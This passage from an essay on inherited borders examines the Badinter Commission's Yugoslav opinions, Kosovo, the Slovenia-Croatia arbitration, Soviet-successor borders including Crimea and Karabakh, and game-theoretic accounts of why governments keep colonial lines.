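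This point has some merit, and Craven makes a similar one by a different argument. He says that creating states and drawing their borders are separate processes, and that the Commission used a rule about borders to decide which territories could become states. Once it had done so, the rule itself provided no reason to stop at the republics. If Croatia could leave Yugoslavia with its old boundaries, perhaps a district could leave Croatia in the same way.

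But the contrast with Africa is overstated. Somalia knew where its border with Kenya was and rejected it, and the other African governments held it to that border anyway. In addition, the Serb authorities in the Krajina had put their territory together themselves from 1990 onwards, so it had no earlier boundary that could have fixed its limits under the rule.

Radan also considers whether the republics had agreed to keep the old internal borders. The statement of 4 October 1991 promised no unilateral changes to borders, but four of the six republics were not at the meeting and nobody signed a formal document. The promise also depended on a general settlement, which early recognition made impossible. The draft convention of 18 October was closer to an agreement, but the republic that most objected to the borders did not consent to it.

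Pellet defended the Commission on grounds of peace as well as law. He wrote that the peoples of former colonies had been wise to keep their frontiers, and that Europeans "must not commit the folly" of giving up the principle. He denied that it made frontiers permanent, since neighbours could still agree to move them. Croatia's foreign minister had just told a French newspaper that he did not exclude "slight modifications". In a French note on the Commission, Pellet states that he had been its expert consultant. He was later the main author of the 1992 advice to Quebec, with Shaw as one of his co-authors. Pellet and Shaw, the opinion's two best-known defenders, therefore both had a professional stake in it, though that doesn't make either of them wrong.

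A narrower version of the rule would have served the Commission better. Shaw himself describes uti possidetis as a presumption that applies during the move to independence, "absent special factors", after which territorial integrity takes over. Lalonde (2015), *The role of the uti possidetis principle*, also treats it as only a presumption about where a former colony's boundaries lie. Lalonde complains that foreign governments, relieved to have a clear solution, imposed it on the Yugoslav parties as if it were binding. On either account, the Commission could have said that the old lines stood until the parties agreed on others, without claiming that the law had already settled the matter.

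### The wars

The fighting in Croatia had mostly paused when the judges published their opinion on borders. A ceasefire had begun on 3 January 1992, and United Nations troops later took up positions in the Serb-held areas. The ceasefire lasted, with interruptions, until 1995, when the Croatian army retook most of the Serb-held land in offensives in May and August. Between 150,000 and 200,000 Serbs fled during the August offensive. Croatia recovered the last Serb-held district, eastern Slavonia, peacefully in January 1998. Estimates of the death toll on all sides are around 20,000. By the 2001 census, Serbs made up only 4.5 per cent of Croatia's population.

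The Bosnian war was far worse. Demographers at the United Nations war crimes tribunal in The Hague estimated that it killed about 104,700 people, some 42,000 of them civilians. About half the population left their homes. Serb forces seized most of the country in 1992 and drove out or killed non-Serbs across much of it. Muslims and Croats also fought each other for nearly a year. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered around 8,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. International courts have found that this massacre was genocide.

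The peace agreement reached at Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995 kept Bosnia's external borders but divided the country between a Muslim and Croat federation, with 51 per cent of the land, and a Serb republic, with 49 per cent. Shaw emphasises that Yugoslavia (by then Serbia and Montenegro) and Bosnia recognised each other within their international borders. Bartoš sees a de facto partition and takes it as proof that uti possidetis had failed. Shaw is describing the old republic border, which survived, while Bartoš is describing the new internal line on which the settlement depended, which largely followed the armies' positions.

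### What a different border policy could have changed

The best-known critic of the border policy is David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who later co-chaired the peace talks. Radan quotes his view that sticking "unyieldingly" to the internal borders was "folly", the same word Pellet had used for abandoning them. Owen thought that refusing to discuss the borders had hampered the Community in July and August 1991 and put all later peacemaking in a "straightjacket".

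Radan goes further and argues that international observers should have supervised votes in the disputed areas, drawn new borders from the results, allowing for geography, and where necessary helped people who wanted to move. He answers the charge that this would have endorsed ethnic cleansing by pointing out that the existing borders led to ethnic cleansing anyway. Following the anthropologist Robert Hayden, he argues that keeping a border that much of the population rejects means either forcing those people to accept it or driving them out, and the Croatian offensives of 1995 support this argument.

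Europe had tried something similar after the First World War. Bartoš recalls that Germany and Poland divided a territory of two million people in 1922 after a vote, and that elsewhere the peacemakers ignored most of the old borders. But they kept Bohemia's historic frontier because Czechoslovakia needed its mines and mountain defences, and this gave the new state three million German speakers. Those Germans' discontent helped bring on the Second World War. Critics of inherited borders can cite this example, but it also shows that governments redrawing borders seldom consider only the wishes of the people who live there.

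Eastern Slavonia and Baranja bordered Serbia, so a vote might have transferred some villages and towns there. The district around Knin bordered Bosnia but not Serbia, so joining it to a Serb state would have meant breaking up Bosnia as well. In Bosnia the peoples lived so close together that any dividing line would have left hundreds of thousands on the wrong side. Under a fair vote, the Bosnian Serb leaders would also have failed to get much of what they wanted, including several Muslim-majority towns in the Drina valley that they took by force in the first weeks of the war.

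Border changes also needed the consent of the side that would lose land, and in 1991 neither Croatia nor Bosnia was likely to give it. The "slight modifications" Croatia's minister had in mind would not have satisfied the Krajina Serbs. Owen's argument is therefore strongest for July 1991, when the killing in Croatia was still limited and open talks about the borders might have kept Serbia bargaining, and much weaker for Bosnia.

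Simmler rejects the charge that uti possidetis caused the war, attributing it to inflated ideas about self-determination and a poor grasp of the rule. The dates support her on the Commission's role, because the Croatian war had been going on for about six months before Opinion 3. They do not rule out harm from the EC's policy, which dated from August 1991. That policy may have done most harm through its timing. Bartoš notes that Poland in 1920 and Israel in 1948 became states before their borders were settled. The EC could have recognised the republics and left the disputed stretches of border for later negotiation, or withheld recognition until the parties had agreed on protection for minorities, without anyone having to draw an ethnic map in advance.

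The rule also gave governments a reason not to grant self-rule. If a republic's boundary, unlike a municipality's, can become an international border, a government that fears secession will prefer municipalities. In 1994 a Serb party in Croatia proposed federal units for Serbs within the country's recognised borders. Radan reports that Croatians rejected the plan because such units might one day secede, as Croatia had.

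### Kosovo

Kosovo was a harder case for the Commission's logic than the Krajina, because Kosovo had an old and well-defined boundary. Albanian representatives declared it independent in the autumn of 1991 and applied to the EC for recognition. The EC refused to consider the application, saying that only republics were eligible.

The Yugoslav constitution partly supported this distinction. It gave the republics a higher status than the provinces, and classed the Albanians as a "nationality", a people whose main state was elsewhere, rather than as one of the founding nations. But the two paragraphs of Article 5 that the Commission relied on also protected the provinces, whose territory and borders no one could alter without their consent. The judges mentioned only the republics, which was natural because Serbia had asked only about those. If they had taken the article seriously as a source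 of law, Kosovo's boundary would have been as secure as Croatia's, although the province would still not have had a right to leave.

After years of repression and a guerrilla war, NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June 1999 to force its troops out of Kosovo. The United Nations then took over Kosovo's administration, under a Security Council resolution that left the province formally part of Yugoslavia. In 2007 the United Nations envoy, Martti Ahtisaari, recommended independence under international supervision. He proposed keeping the provincial boundaries of 31 December 1988, except as amended by a later agreement on the border with Macedonia. This applied uti possidetis, with a critical date chosen to fall just before Serbia reduced Kosovo's autonomy. Kosovo declared independence on 17 February 2008, and more than a hundred states have recognised it. Serbia has not, and Kosovo is still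 not a member of the United Nations.

In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. It did not decide whether Kosovo was a state or had been entitled to secede, so its opinion gives little guidance on borders. The old provincial line left a Serb-majority area in the north inside Kosovo. In 2018 the presidents of Serbia and Kosovo discussed exchanging territory, which the Commission's opinions would have allowed by agreement. The idea collapsed amid opposition at home and from Germany, which feared it would encourage claims elsewhere in the Balkans. EC ministers had given much the same reason for rejecting the Dutch proposal in 1991.

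### Slovenia and Croatia

Slovenia and Croatia left Yugoslavia on the same day and never fought each other, but they disagreed about parts of their border for decades. This is hard to reconcile with Radan's claim that nobody disputed where the lines between the republics ran. Croatia and Serbia also disagree about whether their border follows the present course of the Danube or older land-registry limits, some of which lie on what is now the opposite bank. The Commission's rule could therefore be used to determine where a border lay, as judges had done for Mali.

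Slovenia joined the European Union in 2004, and from 2008 it used its membership to hold up Croatia's accession talks over the border. To end the blockade, the two governments agreed to arbitration in November 2009. They instructed the five arbitrators to apply international law to the land and sea borders, and to ignore anything that either side had done on its own after 25 June 1991. In deciding Slovenia's access to the open sea, the arbitrators could also consider fairness and good neighbourly relations.

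In July 2015 newspapers published recordings in which the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed discussed the confidential deliberations with a Slovenian official. Both resigned, and Croatia withdrew from the case. The tribunal replaced its missing members, decided that the breach had not ruined the proceedings, and continued without Croatia.

The tribunal's award of 29 June 2017 treated the 1991 border between Slovenia and Croatia as the starting point on land. The arbitrators relied largely on land registers to see which republic had recorded each plot. When the registers conflicted, they looked at who had governed the area. Most of the land border caused little difficulty because villages are small and the records were good. The arbitrators placed a former Yugoslav army barracks, on a hilltop called Trdinov Vrh in Slovenian and Sveta Gera in Croatian, in Croatia, although Slovenian soldiers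 had been using it.

The federation had never divided its waters between the republics, so there was no comparable line at sea. The arbitrators found that the Bay of Piran had been part of Yugoslavia's internal waters and looked at how each republic had used it. They gave Slovenia about three-quarters of the bay. They also created a corridor through Croatian waters for ships travelling between Slovenia's territorial sea and the open Adriatic. This went well beyond finding an inherited boundary, but the 2009 agreement had authorised it.

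Slovenia accepts the award. Croatia regards the arbitration as void because of the leaked conversations, and wants a new settlement. Slovenia sued Croatia before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in January 2020 that it had no power to decide the case. Parts of the border remain unsettled, but travellers have been able to cross it without routine passport checks since Croatia joined the Schengen area in January 2023.

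## Republic borders after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up

In December 1991, about a month before the Badinter Commission published its opinion on Yugoslavia's borders, eleven of the fifteen Soviet republics promised to respect one another's existing borders, without any commission having advised them to. Most of those borders have held. The main exception is the border between Russia and Ukraine, which Russia accepted several times and later violated.

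### The republics and the units inside them

Soviet leaders had moved the borders between republics when it suited them. The best-known examples, according to Ratner, are the transfers of Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in 1954 and of a large area from Kazakhstan to Uzbekistan in 1963. Some republics also contained smaller units named after a people, called autonomous republics or, at a lower rank, autonomous regions.

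Under the Soviet constitution of 1977, a union republic could leave, and nobody could change its territory without its consent. The autonomous units within the republics had no right to leave. But in April 1990 the Soviet parliament passed a law on secession that required a separate vote in each autonomous unit on whether to go with the republic or stay in the Soviet Union. Under that law, Georgia might have had to leave without Abkhazia. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, insisted on the law until a coup against him failed in August 1991. When he offered the republics talks on independence a few days later, he no longer mentioned it, according to RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 162* (1991).

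### Russia's threat of August 1991

Ukraine declared independence on 24 August. Two days later Russian President Boris Yeltsin's press secretary, Pavel Voshchanov, announced that Russia reserved the right to raise border questions with any republic that left the Soviet Union, except the three Baltic ones. RFE/RL's analyst Ann Sheehy thought this was an obvious attempt to discourage others from leaving. She expected it to affect Kazakhstan most, because its north was overwhelmingly Slavic. On 27 August Moscow's mayor, Gavriil Popov, went further and named Crimea, Odessa, northern Kazakhstan and the Dniester region of Moldova as subjects for negotiation.

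The threat lasted about three days. Russia's vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, flew to Kiev, and early on 29 August he and the Ukrainian leader Leonid Kravchuk signed a joint statement recognising the existing borders. RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 164* (1991) records that they also promised to cooperate against the "uncontrolled disintegration" of the union. Russia then made a similar agreement with Kazakhstan, which the Los Angeles Times' *Latest Developments* describes as part of Yeltsin's effort to calm fears of Russian expansionism.

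Voshchanov's statement contradicted a treaty Russia had signed with Ukraine in November 1990, in which each accepted the other's territory within the borders then existing in the Soviet Union. Russia had accepted the border while both republics were in the union, questioned it when Ukraine moved to leave, and accepted it again when the threat failed to stop Ukraine.

### The agreements of December 1991 and the Charter of 1993

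On 1 December more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence. Kravchuk declared that Ukraine had no territorial claims on anyone and recognised none against itself (Interfax 2021). On 8 December he, Yeltsin and the Belarusian leader Stanislav Shushkevich met at a government lodge in Belarus and agreed to replace the Soviet Union with a Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS). They claimed authority to do this because their republics had founded the union by a treaty of 1922.

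In Article 5 of the Minsk Agreement (the Belavezha Accords), Belarus, Russia and Ukraine recognised one another's territorial integrity and the inviolability of existing borders "within the Commonwealth". They also promised to keep those borders open to people and information. The leaders of the EC countries welcomed the border clause within days, in a statement that the United Nations (1991) circulated. According to the Presidential Library's *The Belavezha Accords signed*, Russia's parliament ratified the agreement on 12 December and ended the 1922 treaty at the same time.

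The words "within the Commonwealth" could identify the borders between members, or they could mean that the promise lasted only while a state remained a member. On 21 December, at Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, eleven republics signed a declaration that left the words out and referred only to "the inviolability of the existing borders". Georgia and the Baltic republics did not take part.

Like the African leaders at Cairo, the signatories did not mention *uti possidetis*, attach maps or explain how to find a disputed line. But the only borders between them were those set under Soviet law, so accepting "existing" borders had the same effect as applying *uti possidetis juris*.

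The presidents repeated the promise in the Charter that the Commonwealth of Independent States (1993) adopted at Minsk on 22 January 1993. Article 3 commits members to recognise existing frontiers and to refrain from "any acts aimed at separation of foreign territory". It also lists the right of peoples to self-determination and calls all these principles "equivalent". Separatists could cite that wording, but the ban on helping to separate another state's territory was clear. In a memorandum of the Commonwealth of Independent States (1995), members promised not to support groups in their own territory that worked against another member's borders.

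According to Ratner's notes, all twelve non-Baltic republics had joined the Charter by 1994, but the United Nations' treaty record lists only ten ratifications, with none from Ukraine or Turkmenistan. Ukraine never ratified the Charter, so Russia's promises to Ukraine rested on other agreements.

### What the European Community recognised

The EC handled the Soviet republics more cautiously than the Yugoslav ones. In guidelines of 16 December 1991, it asked new states in both regions to respect all frontiers, which could change only peacefully and by agreement. On 31 December it said that it was ready to recognise eight former Soviet republics, and that recognition did not mean accepting any republic's position on territory disputed between two or more of them. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan followed in January. Georgia had to wait until March because of its chaotic internal situation, according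 to a draft report by the Council of Europe (1998).

The disclaimer let European governments recognise both Armenia and Azerbaijan without ruling on Nagorno-Karabakh, but the guidelines still barred either side from changing the old boundary by force. In Croatia, by contrast, the EC had treated the republic boundary as settled.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania maintained that the Soviet annexation of 1940 had been illegal and that they were the same states as before the war. On that view, Soviet internal borders should have had no authority over them. Estonia and Latvia nevertheless ended up living with the borders Soviet leaders drew in the 1940s, when they transferred strips of both countries to Russia. Foreign governments did not try to recover the land. According to the Council of Europe's report, when Switzerland restored relations in August 1991, its spokesperson referred to the Baltic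 states "within their actual borders". Latvia gave up its claim by treaty in 2007. Estonia signed border treaties with Russia in 2005 and 2014, but neither has come into force.

### The Czech and Slovak division

Czechoslovakia had been a federation of two republics since 1969. After elections in June 1992, the Czech and Slovak prime ministers, Václav Klaus and Vladimír Mečiar, could not agree on how to run it and negotiated its dissolution, which took effect at midnight on 31 December. According to the Council of Europe's report, the division raised few legal problems because both sides had agreed how to carry it out. Neither claimed to be the old state under a new name, and they divided most of the federal property according to population.

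The Czech-Slovak border largely followed the old line between Moravia and the Kingdom of Hungary, and few people had reason to contest it. Slovaks made up about 3 per cent of the Czech population and Czechs about 1 per cent of Slovakia's. Most lived scattered through towns far from the border, unlike the concentrated Serb population of Croatia's Krajina. The line was inconvenient in places, so the two governments exchanged small areas of equal size, including two hamlets, in a 1996 treaty. Some residents objected, but the exchange did not lead to fighting.

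This was an easy case, so it says little about what the rule can do when a large group rejects the border.

### Karabakh, Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria

Four groups of leaders refused to accept that the republic borders now decided which state they lived in. All four lost the legal argument, although their legal positions differed.

Nagorno-Karabakh was an autonomous region of Azerbaijan where Armenians made up about three-quarters of the population. In February 1988 its council asked for the region to join Armenia, and the Soviet leadership refused. In September 1991 the council declared a separate republic, relying on the Soviet secession law of 1990. Azerbaijan abolished the region's autonomy in November, and in December the Armenians voted for independence in a referendum that the Azerbaijanis boycotted. By the ceasefire of May 1994, Armenian forces held most of the region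 and all or part of seven surrounding districts, from which they had driven hundreds of thousands of Azerbaijanis. No United Nations member, including Armenia, recognised the new republic.

Abkhazia, on Georgia's Black Sea coast, had the higher rank of an autonomous republic, and its leaders could point to an old boundary. But the Abkhaz were only 18 per cent of the population within it in 1989, while Georgians were 46 per cent. The Abkhaz won a war in 1992–93, during which most of the Georgians fled. In South Ossetia, an autonomous region where Ossetians were about two-thirds of the population, the Georgian parliament abolished self-government in December 1990, and fighting lasted until the summer of 1992.

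Transnistria, a strip of Moldova mostly east of the Dniester, had no autonomous status in 1991. Between 1924 and 1940 it had been part of a small autonomous republic inside Ukraine. Stalin then combined some of that republic with land taken from Romania to create Soviet Moldavia. The earlier boundary was irrelevant under *uti possidetis juris*, which preserves the boundaries in place at independence, in this case those of 1991. Transnistria's leaders held the territory anyway, with help from Russian troops stationed there.

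Soviet officials had classed some peoples' territories as union republics and others as autonomous regions, and it is hard to justify in principle why that choice should determine which could become states. But the leaders who made the agreements in December 1991 all ran union republics. Russia contained more autonomous units than any other republic. When one of them, Chechnya, declared independence that autumn, Moscow rejected the declaration and later fought two wars there. A rule that let autonomous units leave would have endangered Russia as well as Georgia.

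Russia abandoned this position towards Georgia in August 2008, when it recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states after a five-day war. Georgia had just given notice that it was leaving the CIS, but the CIS Charter requires twelve months' notice, so Georgia was still a member. Russia's recognition is very hard to reconcile with the Charter's ban on acts aimed at separating another member's territory.

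### Crimea from 1954 to 1997

In February 1954 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which acted for the Soviet parliament between sessions, transferred Crimea from Russia to Ukraine. Its decree cited Crimea's closeness to Ukraine and economic ties with it. Crimea depended on the Ukrainian mainland for much of its infrastructure, and Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, may also have wanted support from Ukrainian officials. By 1989 about two-thirds of Crimea's people were Russians. In the referendum of December 1991, 54 per cent of those who voted in Crimea supported Ukrainian independence, by far the smallest majority in any Ukrainian region.

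Many Russian politicians never accepted the result. Russia's parliament declared the 1954 transfer of Crimea invalid in May 1992, and in July 1993 it claimed the naval port of Sevastopol. Yeltsin disowned that claim, and when Ukraine complained to the United Nations Security Council, Russia joined the other members in stating that the parliament's decree had no effect.

Yeltsin's government then accepted the border in increasingly specific terms. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders as Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia and Ukraine confirmed in a May 1997 treaty that their shared borders were inviolable, with no reference to the Commonwealth. Separate agreements let Russia lease its naval base at Sevastopol. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia signed and ratified a 2003 treaty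 describing the land border. By then the border no longer depended on *uti possidetis*, because the two governments had confirmed it by treaty. Putin told German television in August 2008 that Crimea was not disputed territory.

### From acceptance to annexation

In February 2014 protests in Kiev drove out Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, who under Russian pressure had rejected an agreement with the European Union. Within days Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament. The occupiers held a referendum on 16 March, and Russia annexed the peninsula two days later. The United Nations General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Russia also backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. It invaded the whole country in February 2022 and in September that year claimed four more provinces, parts of which its army had never held.

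Putin argued in 2014 that the 1954 transfer of Crimea to Ukraine had broken Soviet constitutional rules. His argument has some basis, because the presidiums of the republics approved the transfer without full votes of their parliaments. But Soviet and Russian authorities then treated Crimea as Ukrainian for 37 years, and a judge applying *uti possidetis juris* would look at Soviet law as it stood in 1991. Russia's later treaties further weaken the objection.

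In a July 2021 essay, Putin in effect proposed a different critical date. He endorsed an argument by Anatoly Sobchak, the former mayor of St Petersburg, that republics which had cancelled the 1922 treaty should leave with the territory they had brought into the union. Sobchak had taken part in the Kiev talks of August 1991, at which Russia accepted the existing borders. Under the 1922 borders, Crimea would belong to Russia, but Taganrog, now a Russian port, would belong to Ukraine, and Kazakhstan, then part of Russia, would have no territory. No government had proposed the 1922 date as a general rule in December 1991.

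The border and the law were the same in 2014 as in 1997, so the explanation for the annexation must lie in Russia's interests. In the 1990s Russia wanted the nuclear warheads out of Ukraine, needed a lease at Sevastopol and was fighting separatists of its own in Chechnya. By 2014 the warheads were gone and a loyal leader controlled Chechnya. Russia therefore had less to lose from breaking the rule, which explains why it could act, but the timing fits the fall of Yanukovych better. Russian leaders seem to have tolerated the border as long as they expected Ukraine to stay close to Moscow, much as Voshchanov had linked borders to membership of the union in 1991. Others see the annexation as a reaction to NATO expansion, or as Putin's attempt to regain popularity at home. These explanations are compatible, and under any of them Russia's acceptance of the border was more conditional than the treaties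 it signed.

### Armenia and Azerbaijan return to 1991

Azerbaijan recovered the districts around Karabakh and part of the region itself in a war in autumn 2020. In September 2023 it took the rest in about a day, and more than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled to Armenia. The republic border had remained in place for three decades without matching control on the ground, and Azerbaijan's army finally enforced it.

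After Azerbaijani troops moved into positions inside Armenia in 2021 and 2022, Armenia also needed to invoke the Soviet border. Its prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, could do so only if he accepted that border around Karabakh as well. In Prague in October 2022, he and Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, confirmed that their countries recognised each other's territorial integrity on the basis of the United Nations Charter and the Alma-Ata Declaration.

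The Alma-Ata Declaration committed Armenia and Azerbaijan to their Soviet-era border but did not include a map. Soviet maps from different years showed different borders, and both republics had exclaves, pieces of land surrounded by the other. In April 2024 the two border commissions agreed on a first stretch of about 12.7 kilometres, using a Soviet military map from the 1970s. Armenia therefore gave up the land of four abandoned Azerbaijani villages it had held since the early 1990s. Large protests followed in Armenia, where people in nearby villages feared for their road and their safety. In August 2024 the commissions formally adopted the Alma-Ata Declaration as the basis for the rest of the border, which is roughly 1,000 kilometres long.

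Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan had a similar dispute over maps, with one side relying on documents from the 1950s and the other on those from the 1920s. After border fighting in 2021 and 2022 killed well over a hundred people, they settled the entire border in March 2025 through negotiation and land exchanges.

On 8 August 2025 the Armenian and Azerbaijani foreign ministers initialled a peace treaty in Washington. Its first article states that the boundaries between the former Soviet republics became the international borders of the independent states, which applies *uti possidetis juris* without naming it. In the text, both governments also give up any territorial claims on each other. Azerbaijan would sign only if Armenia changed its constitution. The constitution's preamble refers to an independence declaration that cites a 1989 decision to unite with Karabakh. Pashinyan planned to put a new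 constitution to a referendum after the parliamentary election of June 2026.

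## Why rival governments accepted lines they had not drawn

Armenia's government accepted the Soviet border around Karabakh when it needed that border for its own protection. Most governments accepted their inherited borders under less pressure, even when they thought them bad.

Governments may have accepted these lines for five main reasons: they feared outside powers, they feared their neighbours' claims, the old line was the obvious one to settle on, rulers wanted to keep the units they already governed, or the states that grant recognition put pressure on them. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so it helps to ask what each predicts and where that prediction failed.

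### Fear of outside powers

If governments kept the old lines to keep foreigners out, they should have agreed most readily when a foreign attack seemed likely, and quarrelled again once the danger had passed. The Lima treaty of 1848 fits this pattern, because reports of Flores's expedition had brought the delegates together. The timing also fits for Chile and Bolivia, which signed their first treaty on the Atacama in 1866, as allies in a war against Spain, and went to war with each other in 1879. But their treaty was a compromise that set the border at a parallel of latitude and shared the revenue from minerals on either side. A common enemy gave the two governments a reason to stop arguing, but no particular reason to choose the colonial boundary.

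African leaders had Katanga's Belgian-backed secession in mind. Yet Jackson and Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, count the restraint of outside powers among the reasons the inherited states survived. They found that non-African governments seldom intervened uninvited. Most of the exceptions were raids by South Africa, Rhodesia and Portugal, whose governments were already international outcasts. France also restored a government in Gabon in 1964 and overthrew one in the Central African Republic in 1979. None of these interventions changed a border. The leaders who met at Cairo in 1964 couldn't have known how restrained outside powers would be, so fear of foreign-backed secession may still have influenced them.

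Somalia is harder to explain this way. An outside power, the Soviet Union, made its challenge possible by arming the Somali forces that invaded Ethiopia in 1977.

### Exposure to neighbours' claims

Aklilou told the leaders at Addis Ababa that they would all lose if Africans began to redraw the map, and scholars have since made this the standard explanation for why African governments accepted their borders. Saadia Touval, who wrote *The Organization of African Unity and African Borders*, developed an early version. In *The creation and maintenance of national boundaries in Africa*, Herbst (1989) argues that keeping arbitrary borders was a rational response to how Africa's peoples were distributed. Herbst writes that everyone knew any change would start "an infinite period of chaos", in a passage quoted in *I'll mind my own business if you mind yours* (Knutsen 2011).

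Jackson and Rosberg compare the African governments to the individuals in Thomas Hobbes's political theory, who submit to a common ruler because they fear one another. The comparison is imperfect because the OAU could not rule anyone. They describe the organisation as a club of statesmen with a few rules and little staff or money of its own. Its members supported the rules because each government feared that neighbours would arm its internal enemies.

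Jackson and Rosberg also consider the objection that African armies were too weak to take land from one another. They reply that Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979, and that rebels from Katanga twice invaded Zaire, as the Congo was then called. These cases show that weak forces could cross a border, but not that they could hold and govern the land beyond it, which is harder. Military weakness probably explains more of the restraint than they allow.

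If governments' positions depended on their exposure to territorial claims, those with the most to lose should have defended the old lines most firmly, and those with the least to lose should have objected. That is roughly what happened in 1963. Kenya stood to lose the Northern Frontier District, and its delegation said that Somalis who did not want to live in Kenya were "perfectly free to leave us and our territory". Somalia's president, Osman, said in a remark quoted at the front of *Cold War Fallout* that no other African nation was divided from its own people along the whole length of its borders. If he was right, Somalia could expect little from a bargain in which everyone gave up their claims.

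### An illustrative game

Suppose that two neighbouring governments each claim a piece of the other's land, and that each piece is worth 4 to both of them. A government that presses its claim succeeds half the time, so the claim is worth 2 on average. Each side also loses 1 in every dispute, even if it wins.

If both governments press their claims, each expects to gain 2 from its own claim, lose 2 to its neighbour's and lose another 2 from the two disputes themselves, for a net loss of 2. If both keep the old line, each gets 0, so both would be better off leaving the border alone.

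But either government could do better still by breaking the rule alone. A government that presses its claim while its neighbour stays quiet expects 2 − 1 = +1, and the neighbour expects −2 − 1 = −3. If the game is played only once, pressing is the better choice whatever the neighbour does, because +1 is better than 0 if the neighbour stays quiet and −2 is better than −3 if it presses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had held back.

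Neighbours, however, have to deal with each other year after year. Suppose that one breach destroys the rule, so that everyone presses their claims from the next year onwards. The government that broke the rule gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later year. Its discount factor, *d*, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to next year relative to this year. The discounted losses add up to 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + …, or 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The government does better by keeping the line if this total is greater than 1, which means that *d* must be greater than 1/3.

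This condition is easy to meet, even for rulers who might be overthrown. Jackson and Rosberg count more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 1958 and the summer of 1981. Even at that rate, the average country's chance of a successful coup in a given year was well under one in ten. Most rulers could therefore expect to still be in power to face the consequences of a border war.

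A *net claimant* is a government that would gain more from its claims on others than it would lose from theirs. If nobody has a claim on its land, it expects +1 from each claim it presses, even in a general conflict. However much such a government cares about the future, the threat that everyone else will start pressing claims doesn't deter it, which fits the case of Somalia.

It also suggests why Aklilou said that Ethiopia would have historical claims on Somalia. Somalia wanted land in Ethiopia, Kenya and French Somaliland. With these numbers, its three claims would gain it 3 if it faced none in return, but a single Ethiopian counterclaim would subtract 3 and cancel the gain.

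Knutsen's model is the closest published model to this game. Its players are rulers who want most of all to stay in office. A ruler who intervenes in a neighbouring country wins a prize, but an intervention against him may remove him from power. Each ruler follows a grim trigger strategy, leaving the other alone until the other intervenes and then never cooperating again. In Knutsen's example, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 and an 80 per cent chance of surviving an intervention would intervene only if the prize were worth about three times as much to him as holding office. If his chance of survival were 99 per cent, a prize worth about a fifth as much as his office would be enough.

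Restraint comes almost too easily in this model, because Knutsen also assumes that the prize is worth less than a ruler expects to lose when a neighbour intervenes. In the first example, that limits the prize to a fifth of the value of office, far below the level that would tempt him. The more useful result is that rulers have less to lose by intervening if they feel threatened by a neighbour even when it leaves them alone. Knutsen's example is Nigeria, which took the lead in sending a West African force into Liberia's civil war in the early 1990s. Nigeria's rulers feared that the successes of the Liberian rebel Charles Taylor might lead to their own overthrow. Knutsen treats Tanzania's invasion of Uganda as retaliation, because Amin had first let his soldiers plunder northern Tanzania. Tanzania removed Amin but kept no Ugandan land, so it broke the rule against intervention without challenging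 the border.

### What the game leaves out

The two governments in the game are equally strong. Suppose instead that the stronger one wins three disputes out of four, whoever started them. If both press their claims, it expects to gain 3, lose 1 and lose another 2 to the conflict itself, which comes to 0, so a general conflict leaves it no worse off than if both kept the line. The weaker government expects 1 − 3 − 2 = −4, so it has a strong reason to offer a deal.

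Outside enforcement, by contrast, makes a claim less likely to succeed, because other governments help whoever holds the land. Once the chance of success falls below one in four, the claim is worth less than the dispute costs, and even a net claimant does better by not pressing it.

The game also gives every piece of land the same value, but governments and voters may care far more about a district where their own people live. A government that values the land it claims at more than 8, and the land it might lose at only 4, would rather have a general conflict than keep the old line. A government that puts a low value on the land it claims has more reason to keep the line. In *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*, Herbst explains that sub-Saharan Africa was so thinly populated that rulers had seldom fought for land. In 1975 the region had 13.6 people per square kilometre, about as many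 as Europe had in 1500. Before colonial rule, African armies had mostly fought to capture people, cattle and treasure. Most African governments may therefore have given up less at Cairo than European governments would have. Somali herders, who needed the pastures of the Ogaden, were an exception.

The most doubtful assumption is that one breach destroys the rule for everyone. Morocco began taking over Western Sahara in 1975 and Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977, but no rush of claims followed elsewhere in Africa. Most governments kept to their existing borders and tried to stop the offender from benefiting. In 1977 the Soviet Union switched its support from Somalia to Ethiopia, which drove the Somalis out with Cuban help. Ethiopia's army then stopped at the old border. Knutsen cites the political scientist Mark Zacher, who found that governments had challenged Africa's territorial rule eight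 times after 1973 and succeeded only once, in Western Sahara. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but one success in eight is well below the one in four that would make a claim worth pressing.

Punishing the offender is also a more believable threat than general conflict. If Mali had responded to Somalia's attack on Ethiopia by invading Upper Volta, it would only have harmed itself. Other African governments could refuse to recognise a Somali conquest with little harm to themselves. But expelling an army takes soldiers and weapons, and in the Ogaden, Ethiopia got most of its outside help from the Soviet Union and Cuba.

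### Why the old line and not a better one

A government exposed to claims had reason to want a settled border, but this does not explain why it would choose the colonial one. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), pointed out that bargainers need somewhere to stop. If one government gives up a village beyond the old line, its neighbour may ask for the next village too. A well-known line gives both a reason to stop there.

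Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, apply a similar idea to new borders in the twentieth century and find that most followed earlier administrative lines. They argue that old lines solve both the immediate problem of bargaining over where the border should run and the long-term problem of coordination, since soldiers, tax officials and traders on both sides need to act on the same line for years.

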